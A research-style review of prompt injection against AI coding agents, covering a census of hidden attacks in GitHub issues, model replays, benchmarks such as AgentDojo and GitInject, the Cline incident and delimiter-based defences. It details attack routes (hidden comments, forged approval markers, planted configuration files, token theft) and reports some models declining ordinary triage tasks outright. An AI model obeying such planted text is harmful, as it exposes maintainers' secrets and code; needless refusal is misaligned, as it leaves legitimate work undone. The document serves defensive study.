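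Outsiders apparently wrote all of the attacks except the eleven copies and two others that came from a repository's owner. Few used new accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author still has an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time. Some authors may have been security researchers or bounty hunters, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo counted those six because such services can receive real secrets, but excluded 11 harmless tests that were labeled as such.

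On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, one had changed, and eight were gone. The account behind the eleven copies had removed seven of the eight, and Microsoft's Wassette project, the only target to delete an attack, had removed the eighth. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, and an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

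### Markers that outsiders could forge

Projects coordinate agents through hidden comments because all the agents can already read and write in an issue's discussion. In the aidevops project, an agent about to start on an issue posts a hidden claim with its name, the time and a random value. It waits eight seconds, rereads the discussion, and continues only if its claim came first. A language model reads the hidden comment in 986 of the 1,519 cases that Nakibly and Babo found, and an ordinary script reads it in the other 533, for example to decide which of several Copilot agents gets an issue.

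Project members and the projects' own bots wrote about 97 percent of these markers, but the markers don't prove who wrote them. They are plain text, and anyone can look up the exact wording on a public repository through GitHub's API. An outsider could post a comment with the same marker, and a program that doesn't check the author would act on it. Forty-seven of the markers, in ten projects, record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a check that someone bypassed. An attacker could forge one of these to get code past review.

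Nobody has demonstrated this possible weakness so far. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. The fake note in Microsoft's repository came closest, but its author had invented the format.

Forgery is also easier to prevent than prompt injection in general. GitHub records who posted each comment, so a script can discard markers from outsiders before they reach a model. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden text that outsiders write, because removing every hidden comment would also disable the projects' own markers.

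### Replaying the attacks

The census counts attempts and doesn't show whether any succeeded. To gauge whether they could, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attempts offline against five models. Each model received the item's title and raw Markdown, with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could call four simulated tools, for running a shell command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment. The researchers recorded the calls in the model's first response without carrying them out.

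They then repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total. They counted an action as obedience only if the model took it when the hidden text was present and not when it was absent. This excluded actions a model might take anyway, such as listing the files in a folder.

| Model | Obeyed, of 43 | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection | Returned no answer with comments removed |
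|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed the hidden instructions in 19 percent of the attacks, in one case only partly. It followed them in four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, four of the 19 attempts at theft and none of the 16 side jobs, eleven of which used the same text. When the target was a triage agent, it followed them in seven of 17 attacks, or 41 percent. Because triage agents run on every new issue, projects have a reason to choose a small, cheap model for them.

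The other four models followed none of the hidden instructions. This is good evidence that they resist attacks like these, but 43 attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate. Even if the attacks were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

Two of the Claude models did much of their resisting by not doing the task at all. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16. In a real project, those issues would have gone unlabelled and that code unreviewed. The models refused some of these items even without the hidden text, apparently because of the visible part. An outsider could exploit such refusals by adding a crude injection to an issue just to stop an agent from handling it. Sonnet did better in many of its other runs, completing the task and warning about the injection.

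No model obeyed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost certain to happen, because the census covered only instructions inside HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing the comments removed the instructions too. The result is still useful because GitHub says it withholds such comments from its Copilot cloud agent. That filter would have stopped all 43 attacks, but it would not stop visible instructions.

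The replay could underestimate or overestimate how often agents in real deployments would obey the hidden instructions. Each model gave only one response, so an agent that would have read a file first and obeyed afterwards counted as resisting. On the other hand, the targeted projects may have warnings in their prompts or limits on their tools that the replay didn't reproduce.

### Instructions in plain view

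The census's biggest omission is injections in visible titles or descriptions, which can steer an agent just as well as hidden ones.

One serious case involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a triage agent that anyone could start by opening an issue, and the workflow put the issue's title straight into the prompt. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan describes tests on a copy of the repository in which a visible instruction in the title led the agent to install outside code every time. An attacker could then have reached the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

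Cline removed the workflow on February 9, 2026, after the researcher published the flaw, but it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed another program on users' machines. Cline replaced the unauthorised version about eight hours later. The researcher presumes this person got in through the triage agent, but this is unconfirmed.

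Other gaps also make the count of 43 a minimum. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in comments, but they could search only the archive's small sample. The archive also lacks pull request descriptions after October 9, 2025, so the census has none from then until the crawl began in June. The reviewers saw only what the two classifiers had passed on, so they could not recover an attack that either had missed. GPT-5.6 Luna did the first screening and was also the only model that obeyed attacks in the replay. Nakibly and Babo had marked the hidden text with delimiters to protect the classifiers, but any injection that still stopped Luna from flagging it would be missing from the results. The census also covers only public projects, so it doesn't measure how often employees or contractors try attacks like the Azure DevOps one inside a company.

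### The same question on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues did a similar census of web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed about 15,400 injections, including some from two additional search services. Nakibly and Babo calculate a rate of 13 per million pages from this total, close to their own 16 per million items on GitHub. Without the results from those services, which came from searches specifically for injections, the web rate is about 10 per million. Both censuses include defensive text as well as attacks, so neither gives an attack rate.

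Keyword search worked much better on the web, where 43 percent of matches in the main collection were real injections, compared with 6 percent in the GitHub trial. More than half of the web injections were meant to make an AI produce garbage. Many others were meant to protect content or detect bots, and only 13 to extract secrets or a system prompt. Attempted theft made up about ten times as large a share of findings on GitHub, where agents that read strangers' text are more likely to have access to valuable information.

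Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of their injections on 13 models that were summarising the pages. Small models followed the injections up to 8 percent of the time when they received only a page's plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure, which can show that a passage was hidden.

### Why attacks can be both rare and easy to demonstrate

The census's rate of one attack per 3.3 million items measures how often people attempt an attack. It doesn't contradict the many successful demonstrations, which show what happens if somebody attacks a suitable target, or the 4,174 workflows that Fendley and colleagues found an outsider could hijack. The rate's denominator also includes every issue and pull request on GitHub, many of which probably never reach an agent with useful permissions.

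Demonstrations also leave little public evidence. *GitInject* (2026) describes an open-source tool that creates temporary repositories and runs real GitHub workflows in them, so researchers can test an attack repeatedly without a victim. Attackers can prepare the same way and post only the finished version. The census excluded tests that owners ran on their own projects, so it would not have counted this preparation even if it took place in a public repository.

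Attackers may also have had better options than prompt injection. In April 2026, Google reported that its scan of the web for injections had found mostly pranks and simple experiments, and few advanced attempts at theft. It reasons that such attacks weren't worth the effort when they were difficult and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable, and it found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

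Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that an account describing itself as an AI agent targeted two repositories of the software company Datadog on February 27, 2026. In one, it opened two issues containing instructions for a triage agent based on Claude, which recognised the injections and sorted the issues normally. In the other, it exploited an old kind of flaw that did not depend on a language model. A workflow inserted file names into a shell script without protecting against commands in them, which let the account run its own code. Datadog had limited the workflow's permissions, so the attacker could not reach the main code or important secrets.

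The average rate is also a poor guide to the risk for any one project. Most repositories had no attacks, but the Gemini CLI repository had four hidden ones between March and August 2026, and Microsoft's agent-framework had three in July. Maintainers of a well-known project with a public triage agent can therefore expect attempts. For them, the rate at which their agent follows hidden instructions is more useful than the average rate.

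## Tests of how often agents obey injected instructions

To measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions, researchers have to control both the instructions and everything the agent can reach. Nakibly and Babo did this on a small scale when they replayed 43 real attacks. Larger tests use instructions the researchers wrote themselves, and the reported success rates against coding agents range from zero to 84 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers planted, where they put it and what they counted as success.

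### How a controlled test works

To test an agent that fixes bugs, a researcher might create a practice repository with a failing test, an issue that describes the bug, and a settings file containing a fake password. The agent's task is to fix the bug, but the researcher also adds an instruction to the issue telling the agent to post the password in a comment. When the agent has finished, a script checks whether the password appears in a comment and whether the test now passes.

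Researchers repeat such runs with different tasks and instructions, then calculate two figures. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed. Researchers need both because an agent that fails at every task can have an attack success rate of zero. They also need comparison runs without the planted instruction, as in the replay by Nakibly and Babo.

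AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early test that later work uses for comparison. According to *GitInject*, AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated applications, and it reports utility alongside attack success. The attacks arrive in tool outputs, but the tools are not connected to working services. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise AgentDojo for simply adding malicious instructions to the end of fixed outputs, which they consider unrealistic. Later tests of coding agents use real editors, real workflows or fuller simulations.

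### Instructions in rule files

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code, both with auto-approve on, in *Your AI, My Shell*. They planted instructions in rule files, which tell an agent what conventions to follow in a project. Developers often copy these files from public collections. Each of the 314 instructions described something an intruder might do on a Linux computer, such as creating a user account. In each run, a script opened an open-source project in the editor and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rule file. It then logged the agent's terminal commands for up to three minutes.

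An automatic check counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command similar enough to the one the attacker intended. The match could be loose because different commands can do the same thing. Two of the researchers reviewed 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand and found the check 99.1 percent accurate. About nine in ten successful attacks carried out the whole action.

When Cursor chose the model itself, the success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent across five projects. The rate also differed between editors using the same model. On one project, Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed 69.1 percent of the instructions in Cursor and 52.2 percent in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 75 percent in Cursor and 41.1 percent in Copilot.

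The wording of the attack made a bigger difference. When Liu and colleagues reran 20 of the attacks with the same intended actions but different surrounding text, between 0 and 19 succeeded, depending on the text. Rewording the developer's request had little effect, with 15 to 19 successes. An attack success rate therefore depends on the particular attacks tested as much as on the agent.

The 84 percent figure comes from a test of rule files, which developers write for agents to obey, and the standard request told the agent to follow the file. The figure therefore can't be taken as the chance that an agent obeys a planted pull request description. The models also date from the first half of 2025. The study doesn't report whether the agents completed the refactoring, so it has no measure of utility.

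### Attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* reports eleven attacks that the researchers ran with their open-source tool on CI agents from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. GitHub started the agent each time without waiting for a maintainer's approval. When the attacker wanted a credential, the tool checked whether the agent had published it. For attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a security flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers confirmed each verdict. The researchers used the providers' published workflows, but changed the trigger in Google's workflow to one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. Google documents that option with a security warning.

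Some attacks were in the text of a pull request or an issue, which the workflow puts into the agent's prompt. Others were in a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that the attacker included in the proposed code change. The agent loads this file as standing instructions from the project's owner, even though a stranger wrote it and nobody has merged it.

| Model | Attacks followed in pull request or issue text | Attacks followed in a configuration file |
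|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull request or issue text, but seven followed both attacks in a configuration file. The wording doesn't explain the difference. With all three Gemini models, the same request for Google's API key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in every run when it was in the configuration file.

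Each attack ran only five times per model, so a zero in the table is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent, according to the paper. The table also omits an attack that runs up the project's bill instead of trying to steal anything. A very long pull request description led agents to produce very long answers. This worked with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with Opus it cost the project $1.11 per pull request.

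Attacks run on GitHub itself had different results from simulated ones. The researchers tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task in AgentDojo and two other simulators, then compared the predictions with live results. Fourteen combinations worked live, of which AgentDojo predicted four. It also wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. The other two simulators predicted that nothing would work. The simulators missed attacks on credentials that GitHub leaves on a real runner, and AgentDojo gave false positives for attacks that a real sandbox or network restriction blocks. Six of the ten tasks depended on the state of a real runner, so these error rates don't apply to prompt injection in general.

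The researchers discarded one attack that used an error log. A pull request added a test whose failure message contained instructions, and a workflow passed the failed job's log to Claude so that it could repair the code. When the researchers submitted the pull request from the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs, and Claude moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. When they submitted it from an outsider's account, the workflow's job never ran, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. The attack therefore requires write access, as Manifold's did. A simulator without this GitHub rule would have wrongly shown a serious flaw that anyone could exploit.

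### The same model in different agents

Chen and colleagues built a much fuller simulation than AgentDojo. Their platform imitates more than 50 services, including GitHub, and copies their MCP servers' tools. After each run, a script checks the state of the simulated service. The main results give one score for each of 14 domains, with no separate score for GitHub. The table shows the results for the coding domain when a third party planted the attack.

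| Agent program | Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 93.6% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% | 98.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | 15.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.5% | 99.8% |
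| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 7.9% | 99.6% |

An automated attacker wrote the injections and had up to ten rounds to improve each one against a practice target, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had worked there and used them unchanged on the other agents. The high rates therefore don't apply to an average injection, and an agent with a low rate could still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to it. GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's SDK has the highest rate, possibly because it closely resembles the practice target.

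Utility matters because an agent can have a low attack success rate by being too incompetent to carry out attacks. The model gpt-oss-120b had a low rate, but it completed only half of the ordinary coding tasks. Across the whole benchmark, it often went along with an attack and then failed to carry it out. The two OpenClaw agents with rates below 10 percent completed nearly all their ordinary tasks, so incompetence can't explain their scores.

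GPT-5.2 appears twice in the table, and its rate was 14 points lower in OpenClaw. One reason may be how the agent programs handle tool calls. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out harmful calls and refused afterwards, so a researcher who read only the final answer would mistake these runs for refusals. Perhaps this happens because those kits run several calls in a batch, while OpenClaw and Claude Code run them one at a time.

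How often agents followed injected instructions also depended on where the attacker put them. Across all domains, Claude Code followed 19.7 percent of attacks in data from the simulated services and 31.4 percent of those in tool descriptions. For Gemini 3 Pro in Google's kit, the rates were 26.7 and 63.4 percent. An issue or a pull request description reaches an agent as data from a service.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested instructions planted in a repository's files, found an even larger difference between agent programs. When asked to run the project's tests, GPT-5.4 followed the planted instructions in 51.3 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 11.8 percent in OpenCode, another coding agent. Codex raised an alert in only 10.3 percent of its runs. Unlike in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the developer's wording may have mattered. When asked to prepare the project's environment,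 GPT-5.4 in Codex followed the planted instructions in 17.5 to 37.5 percent of runs across different phrasings of the request. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so some of that variation could be chance.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven applications that connect to MCP servers. They tested poisoned tool descriptions, not tool outputs, so a good result doesn't show that an application handles a stranger's issue safely. They also rated each application's risk from existing reports:

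| Application | Risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Code | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | Medium |
| Cursor, Continue | Medium to high |
| Cline | High |
| Langflow | Low to high |

These ratings are judgments about features and past flaws, and they can't be converted into success rates. An application gets a lower rating if, for example, it asks the user to approve actions, but a user can undo that protection. Claude Desktop has one of the lowest ratings, but it was the application in Invariant's attack on GitHub's MCP server, where the user let the calls run.

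### What model developers report

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from July 2026 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models.

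Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The benchmark figures above aren't specific to coding. For coding, VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites a later test from the Claude Fable 5 system card, which used adaptive attacks and allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The success rate was 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its rate was probably higher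 than Opus 4.6's zero because the test was harder.

### What repeated attempts add

If an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent after 69 attempts and about 95 percent after 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Opus 5's success rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.2 percent. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one success.

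Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. To check this assumption, the table compares the formula's predictions with published rates, including those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
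| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported rate is lower than the prediction in every row, probably because some targets are much easier than others. If one project in 100 has an agent that always obeys and the other 99 have agents that never do, the average success rate is 1 percent after one attempt on each project. It is still 1 percent after 300 attempts on each, because retrying helps only where an attempt has some chance of working.

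In *GitInject*, the researchers had a model reword two attacks in ten ways each, then tried every version in both a configuration file and a pull request description. All 20 attempts through the configuration file succeeded and all 20 through the description failed, the same results as with the original wording. Rewording the description would therefore not have helped an attacker in this test, which covered only one workflow and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

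Dependence between attempts can also help an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and may have a better chance on later attempts. But a maintainer who notices strange issues may block the attacker's account. The 95 percent figure is correct only if each attempt on a given target has a 1 percent chance of success. Maintainers usually know only a benchmark's average, and the rate for their own project may be far above or below it.

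### Why the scores don't line up

The attack success rate isn't calculated the same way in all of these tests. Liu and colleagues tried each instruction once per setup, while in the Gray Swan results, an attack is successful if any of several attempts works. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculated the rate from the attacks the model encountered, so an attack on a page the agent never opened would presumably not count.

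Such details can change what a number means. If the 0.41 percent for Fable 5 is the chance of success on one attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56 percent of the time. The model is far safer if the figure is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked.

The tests also define success differently. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent ran a matching command, even if the command didn't achieve the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the whole goal. If an agent began a theft but failed to complete it, the first test would count the attack as a success and the second as a failure. Ranking agents makes sense only within one test, and even there, if an attack was developed against one agent, unrelated agents may have an advantage.

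A model's score also differs from the score of a product that uses it. In the agentic safety tests for Opus 5.5, Anthropic left out the additional safeguards that it applies in production. Such safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with the model running in Anthropic's own software. The 720 failed attempts that Willison described also faced Claude Code's automatic checks. A developer who uses the same model in another agent program may not get those protections.

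The surrounding software can also make a resistant model easier to attack. *GitInject* tested Claude Code on GitHub and, using workflows written for the study, on GitLab and Hugging Face. An instruction to steal a token, planted in a pull request's description, failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description the same authority as a configuration file, but they didn't inspect the agent to confirm this.

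## Experiments with marking untrusted text

The helper function that Microsoft's pull request tool failed to call puts delimiters around outside text before an agent reads it. Delimiting is the simplest form of spotlighting, a family of techniques that Microsoft researchers described in March 2024 in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al.). The other two forms are datamarking and encoding. In all three, a program changes the untrusted text before the model receives it, and the system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the changed text.

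### One description, marked three ways

Suppose a contributor describes a pull request with the words "Fixes the login timeout. Please run the tests." With the example markers from the paper, the model would receive one of the last three lines below instead of the first:

```text
Unmarked      Fixes the login timeout. Please run the tests.
Delimiting    <<Fixes the login timeout. Please run the tests.>>
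Datamarking   Fixes^the^login^timeout.^Please^run^the^tests.
Encoding      Rml4ZXMgdGhlIGxvZ2luIHRpbWVvdXQuIFBsZWFzZSBydW4gdGhlIHRlc3RzLg==
```

Delimiting marks where the untrusted text begins and ends. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so even the middle of a long document is visibly marked. Encoding rewrites the whole text, here in base64, a standard notation that represents any data with 64 characters. A capable model can read base64 directly, so the agent needs no program to decode it.

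### The original experiment

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. They gave the documents to three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and asked for summaries or answers to questions. An attack succeeded only if the model returned the keyword and abandoned its task, so a summary that mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

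Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the planted instruction in 50 to 60 percent of the summaries. A warning in the system prompt about such instructions made almost no difference. Combining the warning with delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. For text-davinci-003, datamarking lowered the rate from 40 percent to zero. In question answering, the rates with datamarking were 8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 percent for GPT-4 and zero for text-davinci-003.

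Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding had little effect on GPT-4's scores but greatly lowered those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made mistakes when decoding the text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended using at least datamarking, and encoding for the most capable models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models had no tools and nobody tried to adapt the planted text to the marking. The definition of success also leaves out the case that matters most for a coding agent, in which the agent finishes the developer's task and also carries out the attacker's instruction.

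Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiters, because an attacker who learns what they look like can copy them. A year later, Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) still included delimiters among its recommended measures, and the Azure DevOps server uses them. One reason may be that delimiters leave the text intact. Pull requests and build logs often contain code, and replacing the spaces in a Python program removes the indentation that determines its structure. Hines and colleagues suggest encoding for code, but base64 makes a text a third longer.

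### Why marking helps

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. It probably works partly because it shows the model which words a warning covers. Without marking, the model has to work that out itself, since all the text arrives in one stream. Delimiters show the boundaries of the untrusted text, and datamarking repeats the signal at every word.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into emails that Gemini was summarising. They report that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. Delimiters don't break up tokens, which may be why they did worse in the 2024 experiment. The result also fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking from how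 the text sounds, because markers throughout a sentence, unlike delimiters around it, stop it from looking like something a user would type.

### Why marking fails

A marker is text in the same context as the text it marks. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Moving the tones to other frequencies stopped voices from triggering the controls by accident, but people who could reproduce the tones still made free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by sending control signals over a separate channel. Current language models don't have such a channel.

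Changing the marker for every request makes it harder to copy. If a program picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing the marker. With five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million. An attacker has to write the pull request description before the program picks the marker, so reading the server's source code wouldn't help.

An attacker may not need to copy a delimiter exactly, because a language model interprets delimiters instead of comparing them character by character as ordinary software does. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that models can accept an inexact imitation as a real boundary. The attacker can then pass off false data as trusted data without giving any instruction, so a rule against obeying instructions in marked text doesn't cover this attack. For example, an agent might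 read part of a stranger's comment as a separate record written by a maintainer.

A marker that nobody can imitate still works only if the model respects it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a version of this point with computer-checked definitions. The proof covers any marking that can be undone, meaning that no two texts look the same once marked. For every model that obeys an instruction in plain text, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text in exactly the same way. An agent whose model never obeys marked text is secure, but swapping in a different model can make the same agent leak. Whether marking protects an agent therefore depends on how its particular model behaves, which only testing can show.

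An MCP server is also at a disadvantage because it controls only its own outputs and tool descriptions, while the host controls the system prompt. The published descriptions of Microsoft's helper mention only the delimiters. Unless the host's system prompt explains them, the agent gets the delimiters without the explanation that Hines and colleagues included in their tests.

### When the task is to follow the text

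Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it exports large files, and gives these steps to reproduce the crash:

1. Install the packages in the project's requirements file.
2. Create a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows.
3. Choose PDF as the format and run the export command.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to reproduce a crash and fix it. The three steps for reproducing the crash are commands from a stranger, and they are inside the markers. If the agent takes the rule against obeying marked text literally, it can't do its job. Following the steps means making an exception to the rule, so the developer's safety depends on how well the agent chooses exceptions.

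Suppose the report has a fourth step, installing another package that the export supposedly needs. The package may be a real requirement that the project's developers forgot to list, or it may be malicious. The markers don't help the agent decide, because they show where a step came from, not whether it is safe. The Sentry attack worked similarly, using a fake error report that offered a plausible fix.

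Outside text often contains useful instructions. *PISanitizer* (2025) reports that in 11 of 13 cases examined from the AgentDojo benchmark, the data contained harmless instructions that the agent needed for its task. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, which work by running shell commands. GPT-5 often made the mistake that the fourth step invites, treating planted instructions as prerequisites for the task. It obeyed them in 26.3 percent of runs and completed the developer's task in 94.3 percent, so the developer would usually have had a working result and little reason for suspicion.

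An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore steps it needs. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can handle an instruction it finds in data: execute it, process it as part of the data, or ignore it. Most benchmarks count the last two as equally safe. But if the agent silently skips the 10,000-row spreadsheet, it may never see the crash and may "fix" something else, while its attack success rate stays at zero.

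This difficulty depends on the task. An agent reviewing a pull request has to understand the description but rarely has to follow instructions in it. A strict rule against obeying marked text would therefore interfere little with reviews, where the Azure DevOps attack took place, but much more with fixing bugs.

### Newer models, fixed attacks

Tests on newer models have produced conflicting results on how much delimiters help. *AgentShield* (2026) reports a test of AgentDojo's version of spotlighting, which adds a rule to the system prompt and puts a pair of markers around every tool output (*RAISED*, 2026). For each of four models, the test included 512 attack runs with the marking and 512 without it.

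| Model | Attack success without marking | With delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The increase for GPT-4o mini is small enough to be chance, so the test doesn't show that delimiters do harm. They made little difference to models that already resisted at least nine attacks in ten. The test can't show whether delimiters help GPT-5 mini, because it never obeyed an injected instruction even without them.

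Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested defences on five fairly small models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable. Without a defence, an average of 58.2 percent of the attacks succeeded. Placing everything the agent read inside labelled delimiters that also named the kind of source lowered the average to 25.7 percent. The rate fell for all five models, including GPT-4o mini. The comparison is slightly uneven because, for four of the models, the runs with delimiters covered only seven of the tasks.

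The delimiters also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed, by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and by 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini.

Explicit warnings against injected instructions worked better than delimiters, lowering the injections' success rate to 14.3 percent. In 2024, Hines and colleagues had found such a warning almost useless with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may follow their instructions more reliably. On ordinary work, the warnings raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion by 42.4 points but lowered Gemma's by 16.9.

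Differences in how often attacks succeeded without the defence may explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues chose cases where attacks usually worked, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the AgentDojo test, the models already resisted the easy attacks, and the few attacks that still succeeded may have been the kind that delimiters don't stop. In both tests, the researchers kept the attacks the same when they added the defence.

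### Attacks that adapt to the marking

A real attacker can change the planted text when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. One was spotlighting in its delimiting form, which the researchers tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In each scenario, a language model wrote a planted text, the researchers' software ran the agent on it, and a second model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The first model used the scores and the agent's responses to improve the text, with up to 800 tries.

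The table gives each rate without marking and then with it. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 74% → 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 57% → 39% |
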